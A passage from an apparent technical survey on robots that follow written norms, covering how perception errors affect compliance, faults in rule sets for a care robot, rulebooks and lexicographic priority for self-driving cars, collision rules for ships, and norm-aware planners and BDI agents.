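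Errors also arise because consent can last for weeks, while sensors refresh many times a second. Suppose a robot estimates whether it has consent 20 times a second, based on the user's latest words and gestures. That is about 1.7 million estimates a day, so even an error rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about 17 wrong answers a day. A better design would store consent as a record with an expiry date, but the robot would still have to listen for "stop" all the time, because a withdrawal has to take effect at once. The York language can't record how long a measure's value stays valid, because a measure's definition gives only a name and a type.

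### What a small error rate costs

Suppose a patrol robot must warn everyone it films, and its rule software always sounds a warning when the detector reports a person. If the robot films 200 people a day, one at a time, and the detector misses 1 in 100, the robot will film two people a day, on average, without warning them.

- Expected violations per day: 200 × 0.01 = 2
- Expected violations per year: 2 × 365 = 730
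- Chance of a day without a violation: 0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 13%

Reducing violations to one a year would require a detector that misses no more than 1 person in 73,000, and better rule software would not help.

The 13% figure assumes that misses are independent. In practice, a detector might have trouble with wheelchairs or dark coats and miss the same residents day after day. The average would still be two violations a day, but a few people would suffer most of them. A second look would reduce the miss rate to 1 in 10,000 if the two looks were independent, but a detector that misses someone in a dark coat will probably miss them again in the second image.

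Another option is to make the detector more sensitive. Detectors usually produce a score and report a person when it exceeds a threshold, so a lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. Suppose the robot also starts recording 1,000 times a day when nobody is there, and the detector wrongly reports a person in 1 in 100 of those cases. If the scores for people and for empty scenes follow bell curves of the same width, lowering the threshold has these effects:

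| Miss rate | People not warned per year | False warnings per day | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 730 | 10 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73 | 59 | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 175 | 47% |

Whether this is worth it depends on what the robot does in response. If the warning is a small light, 175 false warnings a day do little harm. But under Rule4, the same false detection makes the drone fly home, possibly before it has found the fire. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the robot should respond when the probability that someone is there exceeds 1/(*k* + 1). For *k* = 50, that is about 2%. The two rules need different thresholds, but both use the same true-or-false measure, which has a single threshold that somebody has already chosen.

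False detections can also slow a robot down. *NavG* (2025) describes a robot whose human detector mistook other objects, some beside a narrow gap, for pedestrians, so the robot kept an unnecessary distance from them. The robot used laser data to correct such errors and pass through the gap.

### How perception affects compliance in experiments

Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, deliberately removed vehicles from what a simulated car could see. The car had to drive 150 metres behind two vehicles that kept braking, and it learned by reinforcement learning. The researchers compared three versions:

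- One version trained with correct perception. It completed 85% of its validation runs, but always crashed when the researchers hid the vehicle directly in front.
- Another trained with hidden vehicles but no information about when they were hidden. It braked more and kept a longer distance. It completed only about 70% of runs even when it could see everything, and when a vehicle in front was hidden it either crashed or waited until time ran out.
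- The last version also received a signal that said exactly which vehicles were hidden. It braked less than the second version and moved closer when the signal said its view was correct. It still completed only a third of the runs in which the errors kept changing.

The signal helped the car adapt but did not make it reliable. A real car would also have to estimate when its perception was wrong, and that estimate could also be wrong.

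Tests of language models that process images suggest that detecting objects is only part of the problem. *NormAct* uses simulated scenes without sensor noise. Gemini 3 Pro, now an older model, followed the unstated norm in 21.6% of scenes when it received only the goal. Adding five general norms from a database raised this to just 24.5%. Adding a written description of the relevant objects and people, with no mention of the norm, raised it to 67.1%, close to the 70.4% it reached when told the rule.

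The model therefore seems to have learned the norms but failed to connect them to the scene. The descriptions may have made the task too easy, though, because people wrote them and chose which facts to include. Mentioning that a door is closed suggests that the door matters. In a further test, a small model generated hints from the image and the goal, including a suggested norm. With these hints, Gemini's compliance reached 50.2%.

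*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested five norms, including ones on littering and knocking, and found that models reasoned better from text than from images. But in *EgoNormia* (2025), an analysis of 100 video tasks attributed most of the models' failures to poor reasoning about norms rather than misperception. These results may both be true because the models usually see the door and the person but don't notice which facts matter for the norm. A written directive helps with this by naming the facts to look for, though not if the robot's camera misses the person.

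### Bringing uncertainty into the rule

A robot can use the probability that a measure is true instead of treating it as simply true or false. Kohaut, Divo and colleagues do this for a small drone in *The Constitutional Controller* (2025). Their "constitution" is a logic program, not a list of plain-language rules. The drone must not fly over red blocks, must stay more than 0.1 metres from yellow ones, and must fly slower than 0.8 metres per second over green ones.

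In the example program, there is a 20% chance that the drone is over a red block. Its distance from the nearest yellow block is about 1 metre, with a standard deviation of 0.2. There is a 10% chance that it is over a green block, but its speed is only about 0.3 metres per second. The drone almost certainly satisfies the rules about yellow and green blocks, so its probability of complying with all three rules is about 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 80%.

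The controller also accounts for how precisely the drone can fly, which Kohaut and colleagues call self-doubt. It learns from test flights how far the drone tends to stray from its intended position at different speeds and headings. It then averages the probability of compliance over the places where the drone might end up. In 45 real flights at three set speeds, the drone never crashed. A baseline with the same rules but no self-doubt crashed 11 times, always at the highest speed.

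The route planner minimises travel time plus a penalty of −α log *P*, where *P* is the probability of compliance and α is a weight. The penalty is infinite if a violation is certain, but finite if a violation is merely possible, so a large enough time saving can outweigh it. The engineer who sets α therefore decides how much risk of a violation the planner accepts to save time.

A stricter method allows an action only if it is acceptable in every situation that perception can't rule out. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of possible answers. The set contains the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%, as long as new images resemble the ones used for calibration. If *S* is the set of possible states, the robot may take only the actions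 allowed in all of them, ⋂<sub>s∈S</sub> allowed(*s*).

Scarbro and colleagues tested this in a simulation of an aircraft that has to follow the centre line of a taxiway. Higher confidence levels made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway, but more likely to get stuck with no permitted action. At 95%, it completed its runs more often than one with an ordinary shield, which assumed perfect perception. At higher levels, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs. The statistical guarantee may not hold in use, because the shield changes where the aircraft goes, and the camera may then take pictures unlike those used for calibration. They leave a full safety guarantee to future work.

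The curtain rule shows why getting stuck can be useful. If a calm user asks for daylight and the robot can't tell whether they are dressed, no action is acceptable in both possible states, because the rule requires open curtains if the user is dressed and closed curtains if they are not. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck agent could take another reading, stop or alert a human operator. A household robot could also ask the user, as ALMI does when it checks whether someone on the floor is okay. However, asking adds possible speech recognition errors, and the patrol robot can't ask a person it hasn't noticed.

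For the patrol robot, a cautious default works better. It could give a warning every time it starts recording, whether or not it detects anyone. It would then warn all 200 people, but it would also give 1,000 unnecessary warnings a day. A light that is always on during recording would warn everyone with little annoyance. When the words of a rule are hard to connect to sensors or actions, the best solution may therefore be to rewrite the rule so that it depends less on those words.

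Caution can also backfire. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of a car approaching pedestrians on a pavement. If the car slows down, they may step into the road because they think it is letting them cross. The paper therefore assigns probabilities to the pedestrians' possible movements and calculates how badly each of the car's options might break each rule. A robot can also limit its caution to the situations that most need it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that uses human-readable rules to flag conditions in which the car should not rely on its perception, although the monitor also makes mistakes.

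### The judgement that remains

People write rules partly so that a robot doesn't have to rely on its own judgement. One objection is that grounding brings this judgement back. The curtain rule may specify exactly what to do when a user is highly distressed, but a neural network determines whether the user is highly distressed. If nobody can explain how it does so, the written rule may give a false impression of control.

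The network's task is much narrower than deciding what the robot should do. Engineers can test how often it detects a person correctly, and improve it without changing the rule. The decision that severe distress outweighs privacy remains in a text that users, carers and lawyers can read. Calinescu and colleagues also want engineers to be able to trace each concept in a rule to the robot's low-level actions, which would help them tell whether a violation came from the rule or from its grounding.

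This is a good reply for `personNearby`, because people who watch the recording will nearly always agree on whether someone was there. It is less convincing for distress or assent, where experienced carers may disagree and there may be no correct answer to test against. Testing also can't determine the right threshold. Choosing between 730 people filmed without warning each year and 175 false alarms a day is as much a value judgement as any "unless" clause, but an engineer may make that choice alone in a settings file. The groups that write the rules could discuss these numbers too, and record the threshold and the reasons for it next to the rule.

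## Rules that conflict

Rules conflict when a robot cannot obey all the ones that apply, which can happen even if the rules are sensible and its sensors are accurate. Engineers can find many conflicts by analysing the rules before the robot runs, and can then rewrite the rules to remove them. Other conflicts depend on circumstances that nobody could list in advance, such as where a van has broken down and what is coming the other way. The robot has to resolve these as it acts, so it needs a way to rank the rules by importance.

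### A fall and a fire

Two of the care robot ALMI's rules can conflict, and engineers can find the conflict by reading them. R2 requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. R3 forbids the same call for four minutes after a fall if the user does not assent. If the user falls and refuses help, and burning pasta sets off the smoke alarm less than two minutes later, the robot cannot follow both rules.

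The ban starts at the fall and lasts four minutes. Once the alarm goes off, the robot has two minutes to call. If the alarm goes off within two minutes after the fall, the rules conflict, because the ban covers the whole period in which the robot has to call.

| Alarm at minute | Call due between | Time left for a permitted call |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 2 | None |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | None |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | None |
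| 3 | 3 and 5 | 1 minute |
| 4 | 4 and 6 | 2 minutes |

Calinescu and colleagues say the rules clash when the alarm follows within three minutes. They also refer to a three-minute ban, although the ban in their printed rule lasts four minutes. If the alarm went off at minute 3, the robot would have to wait for the ban to end but could still call on time. With a three-minute ban, the rules would clash only if the alarm went off in the first minute.

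The rules can also conflict when the alarm comes first. A robot that calls at once avoids the conflict, but R2 lets it wait for up to two minutes. If the user falls and refuses help during that wait, the ban covers the rest of the two minutes.

The repaired rule, R3′, deals with this clash and with R3's other flaw, which is that it forbids a call for an unconscious person. It keeps the first half of R3 and replaces the second:

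```
unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive)
then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute
```

The ban now lasts only one minute, so if the alarm follows the fall, the robot always has at least a minute when it may call. A small gap remains if the alarm went off between one and two minutes before the fall and the robot has not called yet, because the ban then covers all the time it has left to call. The shorter ban also gives less protection to a user who refuses help, because the robot may call against their wishes after one minute instead of four.

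Calinescu and colleagues apply R3′ in the robot through a guardrail that a smoke alarm can override. This closes the gap, but the written rules do not include the alarm's priority, so anyone who checks only the rules will miss it. They also describe the guardrail as blocking the call unless the user assents, without mentioning whether the user is responsive. A guardrail built exactly as described would again leave an unconscious person without help.

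The clash with R2 has a simpler repair. The user refused help only with a fall, but the rules use one event for calling an ambulance and calling the fire brigade. If engineers split it into `CallAmbulance` and `CallFireBrigade`, R2 and R3 cannot clash at any timing because they concern different actions, and nobody has to decide whether fire safety outweighs autonomy. The ban on calling an ambulance for a responsive user can stay at four minutes.

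### Four faults in a set of rules

Feng and colleagues define such faults in terms of traces. A trace is a timed record of events and measures, and ℒ(*Rules*) is the set of all traces that obey every rule. To describe behaviour that people want or fear, they add a kind of statement called a fact, which begins with `exists` and asserts that something happens. The faults are:

- Conflict: there is a possible history, with no violation so far, in which a rule's trigger occurs and no continuation obeys all the rules. R2 and R3 conflict in this sense. In the extreme case, the trigger leads to a violation every time. This happens if one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request and another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after any request.
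- Redundancy: removing rule *r* would not allow any new behaviour, so ℒ(*Rules* without *r*) ⊆ ℒ(*Rules*).
- Insufficiency: the robot can obey every rule and still do something that people want to prevent. If *c* describes that concern, ℒ(*Rules*) ∩ ℒ(*c*) ≠ ∅.
- Over-restriction: the robot cannot do something it is meant to do without breaking a rule. If *p* describes that purpose, ℒ(*Rules*) ∩ ℒ(*p*) = ∅.

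ALMI's R1 is a good test for insufficiency. The robot satisfies it by issuing `RemindLater`, even if no reminder follows. A carer who worries about missed meals could write:

```
exists MealTime and userOccupied
while not (InformUser within 60 minutes)
```

ALMI's three rules all allow this, so they are insufficient to prevent it.

R3's treatment of an unconscious person is a case of over-restriction, since calling support for that person is part of the robot's purpose. Feng and colleagues give another example in which the cause is harder to see. One rule requires the robot to call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and another requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. Each rule sounds harmless, but together they make the robot leave within 25 minutes of the fall, when its designers want it to stay for at least half an hour.

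### Checking pairs and checking the whole set

One of the York tools, based on process algebra, compares rules two at a time. This is enough for R2 and R3, but some faults involve three or more rules. Suppose a robot must call an ambulance within four minutes of a fall, must open the front door within two minutes of calling one, and must keep the door shut for ten minutes after a fall so that a confused user does not wander out. After a fall, the robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three.

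Several rules together can also make another rule redundant. Feng and colleagues consider a rule that the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is undressed. Two other rules make it redundant. Under the same condition, the robot must signal that it is about to open the curtains, and it must open them within 20 minutes of the signal. If that last limit were 40 minutes, the original rule would no longer be redundant.

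(This example works only because Feng and colleagues treat a response with no time limit as due at once. In the process-algebra translation, it has no deadline at all. The robot could delay the signal for hours, and the original rule would not be redundant.)

The N-Check method analyses the whole set of rules together. It translates each rule into a form of first-order logic in which every occurrence of an event is an object with a time. The curtain rule becomes, roughly, "for every request at time *t* from a dressed user, there is an opening between *t* and *t* + 30". A solver then searches for a trace that fits a list of such statements.

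| Fault | What the solver looks for | The fault exists if |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger that always causes a violation | A trace that obeys all the rules and contains the trigger | There is no such trace |
| Redundancy | A trace that obeys the other rules and breaks this one | There is no such trace |
| Over-restriction | A trace that obeys all the rules and contains the desired behaviour | There is no such trace |
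| Insufficiency | A trace that obeys all the rules and contains the feared behaviour | There is one |

When the solver finds no trace, it produces a proof, which N-Check uses to highlight the words in the rules that cause the problem. When the solver does find a trace, as it does when the rules are insufficient, the trace is an example of what could go wrong.

Conflicts that arise only in some situations, such as the one between R2 and R3, are harder to find because the solver would need a history for which every possible continuation fails. N-Check instead looks for a required action whose whole time window is covered by one or more bans. Every conflict it finds is real, but it can miss conflicts in which no required action is itself blocked.

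Ethicists, lawyers, philosophers, psychologists, safety analysts and engineers used N-Check on nine case studies, which included care robots, a drone that looks for tree disease and robots that work beside people in factories. Feng and colleagues report 62 faults in 233 rules, or about one for every four rules. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports 40 faults in the same 233 rules and does not explain the difference. Both totals suggest that even experts often write rules that do not fit together. Neither total measures how serious the faults were, and faults can range from a redundant rule that wastes a reader's time to a rule like the original R3, which could lead to someone's death.

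Finding a fault doesn't help much if the people who wrote the rules can't understand the report. Kolyakov and colleagues asked eight users, including a lawyer, a doctor and a philosopher, about the first version of the software built on N-Check. For each moment in a conflict, this version listed the value of every measure, an average of 25 in the case studies. When rules were insufficient, it showed what could go wrong but not which rules to edit. It also failed to catch typing errors, so users had to guess why their rules did not work.

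The new version lists only the measures that appear in the conflicting rules, suggests rules that might need editing and checks the text as people type. In a test, a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each repaired faults with both versions, and all four were faster with the new one. This is weak evidence, because each person worked on different case studies with each version and the test measured speed rather than the quality of the repairs. The suggestions became less useful when there were many of them. For the forest drone, the software listed nine rules, which was not much better than reading every rule.

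People have to decide what the rules should achieve, because none of these tools can. The tools can test for insufficiency and over-restriction only if somebody has written down the concern or the purpose. For example, a solver won't check for the plumber lying under the sink unless somebody has thought of that case. People must also choose which rule to change once a tool has found a conflict.

### Ranking rules that nobody can reconcile in advance

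Engineers can write an exception to resolve a conflict between road rules, such as letting a car use a cycle lane to avoid a crash, but Halder and colleagues point out that listing every such conflict is often intractable. The alternative is to tell the robot how to choose which rule to break when it can't follow them all.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy, in which a rule is a function *r* that gives each possible outcome a number. Zero means full compliance, and higher numbers mean worse violations. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene, not just the car.

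When rules conflict, the designer has to decide how to measure a violation. If a speed rule gives 0 for compliance and 1 for any speeding, a car that has to exceed the limit briefly does not improve its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes as hard as it can.

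A rulebook is a finite set of these rules with a priority order. Two rules can have equal rank, or no ranking relative to each other. The order on rules produces an order on outcomes:

- Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less.

Consider a car with an obstacle in its path and four possible routes. The numbers are simplified to 0 and 1, except for length.

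| Route | Blocked by obstacle | Too close to obstacle | Crosses lane boundary | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | Shortest |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second shortest |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second longest |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | Longest |

The rulebook ranks not being blocked first and length last. Clearance and lane-keeping come in between, and neither ranks above the other. Every other route beats A because A is blocked. C beats D because it is shorter and otherwise the same. B and C are incomparable because neither is blocked, B is worse on clearance, and C is worse on lane-keeping.

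Censi and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the rulebook leaves open what its writers have not decided. A developer can rank the two rules later. Route B is best if lane-keeping ranks above clearance, and route C is best if clearance ranks higher.

Three kinds of change to a rulebook provably preserve every strict preference it already contains: ranking two unranked rules, merging two rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule at the bottom. A country could therefore publish a basic rulebook that regions and manufacturers extend in these ways without reversing any of those preferences.

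Even if every outcome is terrible, the car has to do something, and a rulebook ranks the outcomes instead of ruling them all out. At least one outcome always has no other ranked above it.

### Passing a broken-down vehicle

Halder and colleagues apply a complete ranking of rules to a car that comes up behind a broken-down vehicle and can pass only by leaving its lane. Avoiding a collision comes first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. The planner compares options on the first rule and moves to the next only to break a tie. This is called lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter.

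Choosing a route by this kind of comparison is called minimum-violation planning, and it is meant as a last resort. The software first tries to find a movement that obeys every rule, and may then try to repair one that almost does. If the car would have to break a rule on purpose, Halder and colleagues think a human operator or an automated checker should approve the plan. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

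A more common method is to multiply each violation by a weight and add up the results. Suppose a collision has a weight of 10 and each step of lost progress has a weight of 3. A vehicle blocks the car's lane and oncoming traffic fills the other, so the car can either wait or squeeze past and scrape the vehicle. Waiting loses five steps of progress, for a score of 15. Squeezing past causes one collision and loses one step, for a score of 13. A car that minimizes its score will therefore choose the collision.

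Raising the weight for a collision to 20 fixes this case, but a larger delay or a few more minor rules could outweigh it again. The designer also has to decide how many metres of lane violation equal one kilometre per hour of speeding. Some reasonable compromises can never be chosen, whatever the weights. If two options violate a pair of rules by (10, 0) and (0, 10), an option that violates them by (6, 6) always has a higher total penalty than at least one of them. Malle and colleagues' proposal that robots add up penalties has the same weaknesses, though they matter less when the norms are about knocking and speaking softly.

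Lexicographic order avoids these problems, but the usual way of computing it is slow. The software searches for the smallest possible violation of the top rule, holds it at that minimum, then does the same for the second rule, and so on. Halder and colleagues replace this series of searches with one. They assign each violation to one of a few levels and pack the levels into a single whole number, with the most important rule in the leading binary digits.

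In the example, collision has one possible step and needs one binary digit, progress has six steps and needs three digits, and lane-keeping has three steps and needs two digits. The packed number is therefore 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane.

| Option | Collision | Progress | Lane | Packed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
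| Pass without returning and get furthest | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane and make little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Stay in the lane and hit the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The car chooses the option with the lowest score, so it passes and returns to its lane. If it can only wait or scrape past, it now waits, because waiting scores 20 and scraping past scores 36.

The formula is itself a weighted sum. It works because the steps cap each violation. The worst combined score for progress and lane-keeping is 4 × 6 + 3 = 27, which is less than the 32 points for a collision. Without a cap, no weight would be large enough for every case.

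The steps also keep a tiny difference on a higher rule from outweighing a large difference on a lower one. Suppose one option violates the top rule by 3.005 and the second rule by 100, while another violates them by 3.006 and 2. Strict comparison prefers the first option because of a difference of 0.001. If 3.005 and 3.006 fall in the same step, the options are compared on the second rule, and the second option wins. The steps can also change the result in ways nobody intended. In the table, the option that gets furthest comes third because its lead is so small that all three passing options fall in the same step for progress. Halder and colleagues found that finer steps bring the results closer to the exact ranking.

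They tested the planner with twelve rules in 1,750 simulated traffic scenes. It took 0.38 seconds on average, while optimising the rules one after another took 4.9 seconds and failed to find a solution in 51.3% of scenes. In the remaining scenes, the two methods produced plans of almost the same quality. At one busy junction, the simulated car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane and braked hard when another driver cut in. But the plans used time steps of 0.2 seconds, so the planner was still too slow to produce a new plan at every step.

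The order of the rules matters more than the speed of the calculation. The broken-down vehicle example ranks progress above lane-keeping, but the list of twelve rules puts lane-keeping sixth and keeping to the schedule last. Under that list, a car would wait behind the broken-down vehicle rather than cross the line, however long the delay. Most drivers would wait a little and then go round, but a fixed ranking cannot produce this behaviour unless it includes a rule about how long to wait.

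### Ships with duties to several neighbours

The law often ranks rules only partially, so someone has to complete the ranking. Suppose one vessel is overtaking a ship and another is crossing from its right. The collision regulations (COLREGS) require the ship to hold its course and speed for the first vessel and turn right for the second. The regulations put avoiding a collision above both duties but do not rank the duties against each other.

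Lercher and colleagues build a planner in which a regulator writes a guideline ranking general concerns and the software applies it to each encounter. For the COLREGS, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, avoiding collisions comes first. Giving way and holding course rank below that, with no order between them. In each encounter, the software works out every ship's duties to every neighbour, measures violations by robustness (how far a movement breaks a formula) and ranks them according to the guideline. The regulator therefore does not have to foresee how many ships will meet or from which directions.

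The best course for one ship depends on what the others do, so the planner treats the encounter as a game. Each ship has a list of possible tracks. A combination of tracks is an equilibrium if no ship strictly prefers a different track from its list while the others keep theirs. When the ships' preferences are based only on the legal ranking, the equilibria are the combinations that count as legal.

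Owners can add their own aims, such as a short route, below the legal duties. They can also rank duties that the law leaves unranked, but they can't reverse a legal ranking. Lercher and colleagues prove that such additions can only remove equilibria, so an owner's preferences can't make an illegal combination acceptable. In one encounter, three ships each had to give way to one neighbour and hold course for the other. This encounter had 102 legal equilibria. Adding preferences about reaching each ship's goal reduced them to 17. Ranking giving way above holding course for one ship left 11, and the opposite ranking for another ship left 6.

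In one version of the method, the ships can coordinate without revealing their aims. Each ship broadcasts the equilibria it would accept, and a public score is used to choose among those on every list. The score compares equilibria by collisions first, then by the sum of violations of the other duties, scaled to make them comparable. The method therefore still uses a weighted sum for duties that the law does not rank.

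In seven simulated encounters with two to four ships, none of the chosen outcomes included a collision. Two encounters had no violations, and the other five had thirteen in total. The software certified all thirteen as forced, meaning that the ship could not have reduced the violation without doing worse on a duty that was ranked higher or unranked. For example, in one encounter, all three ships turned right, which broke their duty to hold course. Every track that kept this duty would have made them worse at giving way.

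This result follows from the definition of an equilibrium and is not an experimental finding. If a ship could reduce a violation and do worse only on lower-ranked duties, it would strictly prefer to switch, and the combination would not be an equilibrium. The certificates are still useful because they identify the duty that prevented the ship from reducing the violation, which a captain or an insurer may need to know after an incident.

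The word "forced" is also weaker than it sounds. A ship that breaks its duty to give way in order to hold its course can pass the test, because the two duties are unranked. And the software checks only the tracks on its list, so it might certify a violation as forced when an unlisted track would have avoided it.

The same comparison can identify ships that ignore the rules. Lercher and colleagues ran four tests in which one ship headed straight for its goal at full speed. Using only public information, the software identified it as a rule-breaker in three. In the fourth, the ship was supposed to hold its course anyway, so its behaviour was legal.

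The method is still far from use at sea. Each simulated ship committed to a complete track before the encounter began. To find the equilibria, the software examined every combination of tracks. The largest case had almost 165,000 combinations, and the number grows exponentially with the number of ships. The method also relies on every ship taking part, but many real ships will have human crews who do not send lists of equilibria.

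### Who should decide which rule gives way

Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set the priorities, after public discussion. Everybody could then know what to expect. For example, a ship's captain can predict an unfamiliar vessel more easily if every manufacturer ranks giving way above holding course. A regulator can also see the effect of a change before making it. When Lercher and colleagues added an existing ranking of vessel types to the guideline, the number of legal equilibria in one encounter with a fishing boat fell from 92 to 50. In the 42 that disappeared, a power-driven ship failed to give way to the fishing boat. If a new priority contradicts an old one, the software detects the circular ranking, and the regulator has to resolve it.

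Regulators can rank broad concerns in this way, but they will not rank every pair of rules for every machine. Both groups leave the rest to manufacturers, who know how well their vehicles brake and detect objects. But manufacturers also have interests of their own. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that cannot stop in time and must either hit an object in its own lane, which would not be its fault, or swerve into an oncoming vehicle, which would be. Their rulebook gives priority to avoiding collisions where the car is at fault, so the car stays in its lane.

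That is a sensible choice if the object is a fallen crate. If it is a pedestrian who stepped out without looking, the same ranking could make the car hit the pedestrian to avoid a minor collision for which the company would be liable. A rule about harm to people, ranked above both collision rules, would prevent this. But a manufacturer that worries mainly about lawsuits has little reason to add one, so regulators should set this priority themselves.

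In a home, the robot can often ask the person concerned. If a calm user wants daylight while undressed, the user is at least as well placed as a ministry or manufacturer to weigh privacy against daylight.

Asking the person present isn't always possible or sufficient. A car has no time to consult its passengers before a crash, and an unconscious person cannot answer. The decision may also affect other people. ALMI's user can refuse an ambulance for themselves, but they can't refuse the fire brigade on behalf of the neighbours. A user with a cognitive impairment might also agree to whatever the robot suggests last.

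Asking users about their preferences early would reduce some of these problems. When the robot arrives, a carer could ask the user what it should do if they fall and say they don't want help. The user would be calm and have time to think, and the robot could still follow a different instruction when the fall happens. This would not help with the burning pasta, but the robot doesn't need the user's opinion there, because R2 also protects other people.

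## Planners, reasoning agents and runtime enforcers

Once people have written and ranked the rules, engineers have to decide which part of the robot's software applies them. If they program the robot's decisions by hand instead of training a model to make them, they can put the rules in the planner, in an agent program that reasons about what to do next, or in a separate enforcer outside the controller.

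The bedroom rule works differently in a planner, a reasoning agent and a runtime enforcer. A household robot must stay out of the bedroom at night unless someone inside calls for help, and if it goes in without a call, it must announce itself. Suppose it has to take a glass of water from the kitchen to the study late one evening. The route through the bedroom takes 4 moves, and the route along the hall takes 9.

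### Rules inside the planner

A planner starts with a description of the current state, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can perform it, and effects. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, usually while minimizing some quantity, such as time or energy.

Panagiotidi (2014), in *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, translated norms into temporal logic and then gave them to a planner in two ways, using a scenario based on traffic law. One way is to add constraints on the whole path, such as G(¬mayEnter ⇒ ¬inBedroom), where `mayEnter` is true during the day and whenever someone calls for help. The other is to build the norm into the planning problem itself. The bedroom rule could then look like this:

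```
enter_with_permission
  requires  atBedroomDoor, mayEnter
  effect    inBedroom
  cost      1

enter_without_permission
  requires  atBedroomDoor, not mayEnter
  effect    inBedroom, owesAnnouncement
  cost      1 + 20

announce
  requires  inBedroom
  effect    not owesAnnouncement
  cost      1

leave_bedroom
  requires  inBedroom, not owesAnnouncement
  effect    not inBedroom
  cost      1
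```

An ordinary planner can solve this problem without any concept of duty. The bedroom route costs 25 in total, with 4 for the moves, 20 for the violation and 1 for the announcement. The hall costs 9, so the robot takes the hall. If it did enter the bedroom wrongfully, it couldn't leave until it had made the announcement.

If boxes block the hall, the only way to the study is through the bedroom, and the planner will choose that route however high the penalty. An engineer can rule this out by deleting `enter_without_permission`, which is called regimentation, but then the planner finds no plan and the robot doesn't deliver the water.

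Planning ahead for duties is harder than planning around bans, because a duty may arise halfway through a plan. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) take prohibitions into account all the time but ignore obligations until something triggers them. They then pursue these obligations one by one, in the order they arose. If dinner time came just before someone fell, a care robot that worked this way would announce dinner before calling an ambulance.

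### A planner that has to predict violations

The bedroom example assumes that the planner knows where each move leads. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In the paper, a simulated robot arm pushes a 9-centimetre cube across a grid of nine cells to the opposite side. The centre cell is off limits, but if the arm first takes the cube to a checkpoint, a sign turns green and the cube may enter the centre. If the cube has already crossed the centre illegally, the sign turns red and the arm must stop. The rules are written in defeasible deontic logic and also include a repair duty to push the cube out of the centre if it is there illegally.

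The software must work out the cube's position from camera images. A learned model predicts the result of each push, and the planner considers sequences of up to three pushes. Waldner and colleagues compared three ways of handling a predicted violation, with 400 runs for each. The last two columns of the table show two ways of scoring the same runs.

| What the planner does with a predicted violation | Reached the goal | Obeyed the centre rule, counting the whole cube | Obeyed it, counting only the cube's midpoint |
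|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 99.8% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Charges a price for it | 95.8% | 44.8% | 55.7% |
| Discards the action | 66.2% | 65.5% | 94.8% |

The penalty for a violation was equivalent to 6.7 centimetres of progress, so the planner crossed the centre illegally whenever the predicted gain was larger. The scores also depend on what counts as being in a cell. The rule doesn't specify whether having one corner of the cube inside is enough, and the engineer's choice changes the strictest planner's compliance by 29 percentage points.

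Most of that planner's violations came from wrong predictions. Under the full set of rules, it complied in 64.7% of runs, but in 93% when the simulator gave it the true positions. Without that information, a 4-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7%, and the arm also reached its goal more often.

Wrong readings also triggered the repair duty. It came into force 129 times for the strictest planner, 68 of them when the cube wasn't in the centre. A household robot with the same fault might announce itself from the hall at night to someone asleep in the next room.

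### Agents that weigh norms against goals

A planner builds each plan from scratch, while many agent programs choose from a library of ready-made plans. In the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are goals it might pursue, and intentions are plans it has committed to. When something happens, the program finds the plans written for that kind of event, keeps those whose conditions are true, and commits to one.

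In 2015, Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, added norms to this process. Each norm consists of an obligation or prohibition, a condition that activates it, a condition that ends it, and an identifier. The ban on entering the bedroom could be ⟨F enter(bedroom), ¬mayEnter, mayEnter, b1⟩. Before the agent commits to a plan, it simulates the plan step by step, updates the active norms after each step, and calculates a score:

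utility = value of the goal + (norms fulfilled × reward) − (norms violated × penalty)

Their example is a flood in area 1. The plan is to isolate the area, evacuate everyone to another area, and send in emergency services from a third. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area, and another requires the emergency services to come from nearby, which here means areas 2 to 4. Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, so the ban on evacuating people there takes effect only after the plan's first step. An agent that checked its norms only at the start would miss the ban.

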